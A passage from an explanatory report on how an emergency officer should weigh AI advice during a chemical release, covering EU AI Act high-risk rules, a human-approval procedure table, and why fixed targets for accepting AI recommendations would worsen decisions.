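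The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that dispatches emergency services or sets priorities for dispatching them. The officer's system would probably qualify if it recommended which crew should go where. A tool that only picked roads or drafted alerts would be less certain to qualify. The duties for uses on this list were postponed in 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027.

### A procedure for the chemical release

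Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. The last column shows which parts have some experimental support and which rest on reasoning.

| | Route | Next gas reading | Public alert | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The crew takes the recommended road unless it enters gas | The officer picks one of two or three places, or none | The system drafts the alert and a person decides whether to send it | Reasoning, from the costs of mistakes |
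| Check | Ask a crew nearby whether the road is open | Ask whether either result would change the alert, and whether there is time | Ask a crew in the district about wind and smell | Evidence from other tasks that sources help people catch errors; the choice of questions is reasoning |
| Approver | The crew leader, or the officer if the road enters gas | The officer | The officer and a second person, with a time limit | Reasoning, and the incident in Hawaii |
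| Feedback | The crew reports its time and any obstacle | The crew reports the reading; exercises reveal what other places would have shown | Investigators reconstruct where the gas went, including districts that got no alert | Evidence that people learn how good an adviser is when they see the right answers |
| Audit | Time and exposure compared with the other road | Share of readings that could have changed a decision | Needless and missed alerts, weighted by their cost to the town | Reasoning, from the definition of a good decision |

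During a release, the procedure does not require the officer to make her own judgement before seeing the advice, because the evidence that this helps is too mixed to justify the delay. If she has already named a road over the radio, the system can show its route only if it differs from hers. In exercises, she should record her answer before seeing the advice, and some of the advice should be deliberately wrong. Trainers can then measure how often right advice corrects her and how often wrong advice misleads her.

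The agency should agree with the town on the threshold for alerts before any release, and promise in writing to defend an officer who follows it. This is the only part of the procedure aimed at the officer who believes the forecast but fears blame. No experiment appears to have tested whether such a promise works.

### Why one target acceptance rate would be a mistake

A manager could set a simpler rule by requiring officers to accept 80% of the AI's recommendations, but this would lead to worse decisions on both the ten routes and the ten alerts from the earlier example. The officer should accept seven of the routes, so the target would force her to accept an eighth that she expects to make things worse. It would also force her to hold back two of the ten alerts, all of which she should send, raising the expected cost to the town from 4.55 to 6.55.

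A target for fewer overrides would also not make officers better at judging advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode an AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those. The different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. A manager could reasonably want fewer overrides after seeing these figures, but officers could meet the target by accepting more advice of both kinds.

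The right rate of acting on alarms can also change within an hour. At the 18% threshold, which allows for people responding less after needless alerts, the officer should act on none of the detector's alarms in routine conditions, but on all of them once the tank has split.
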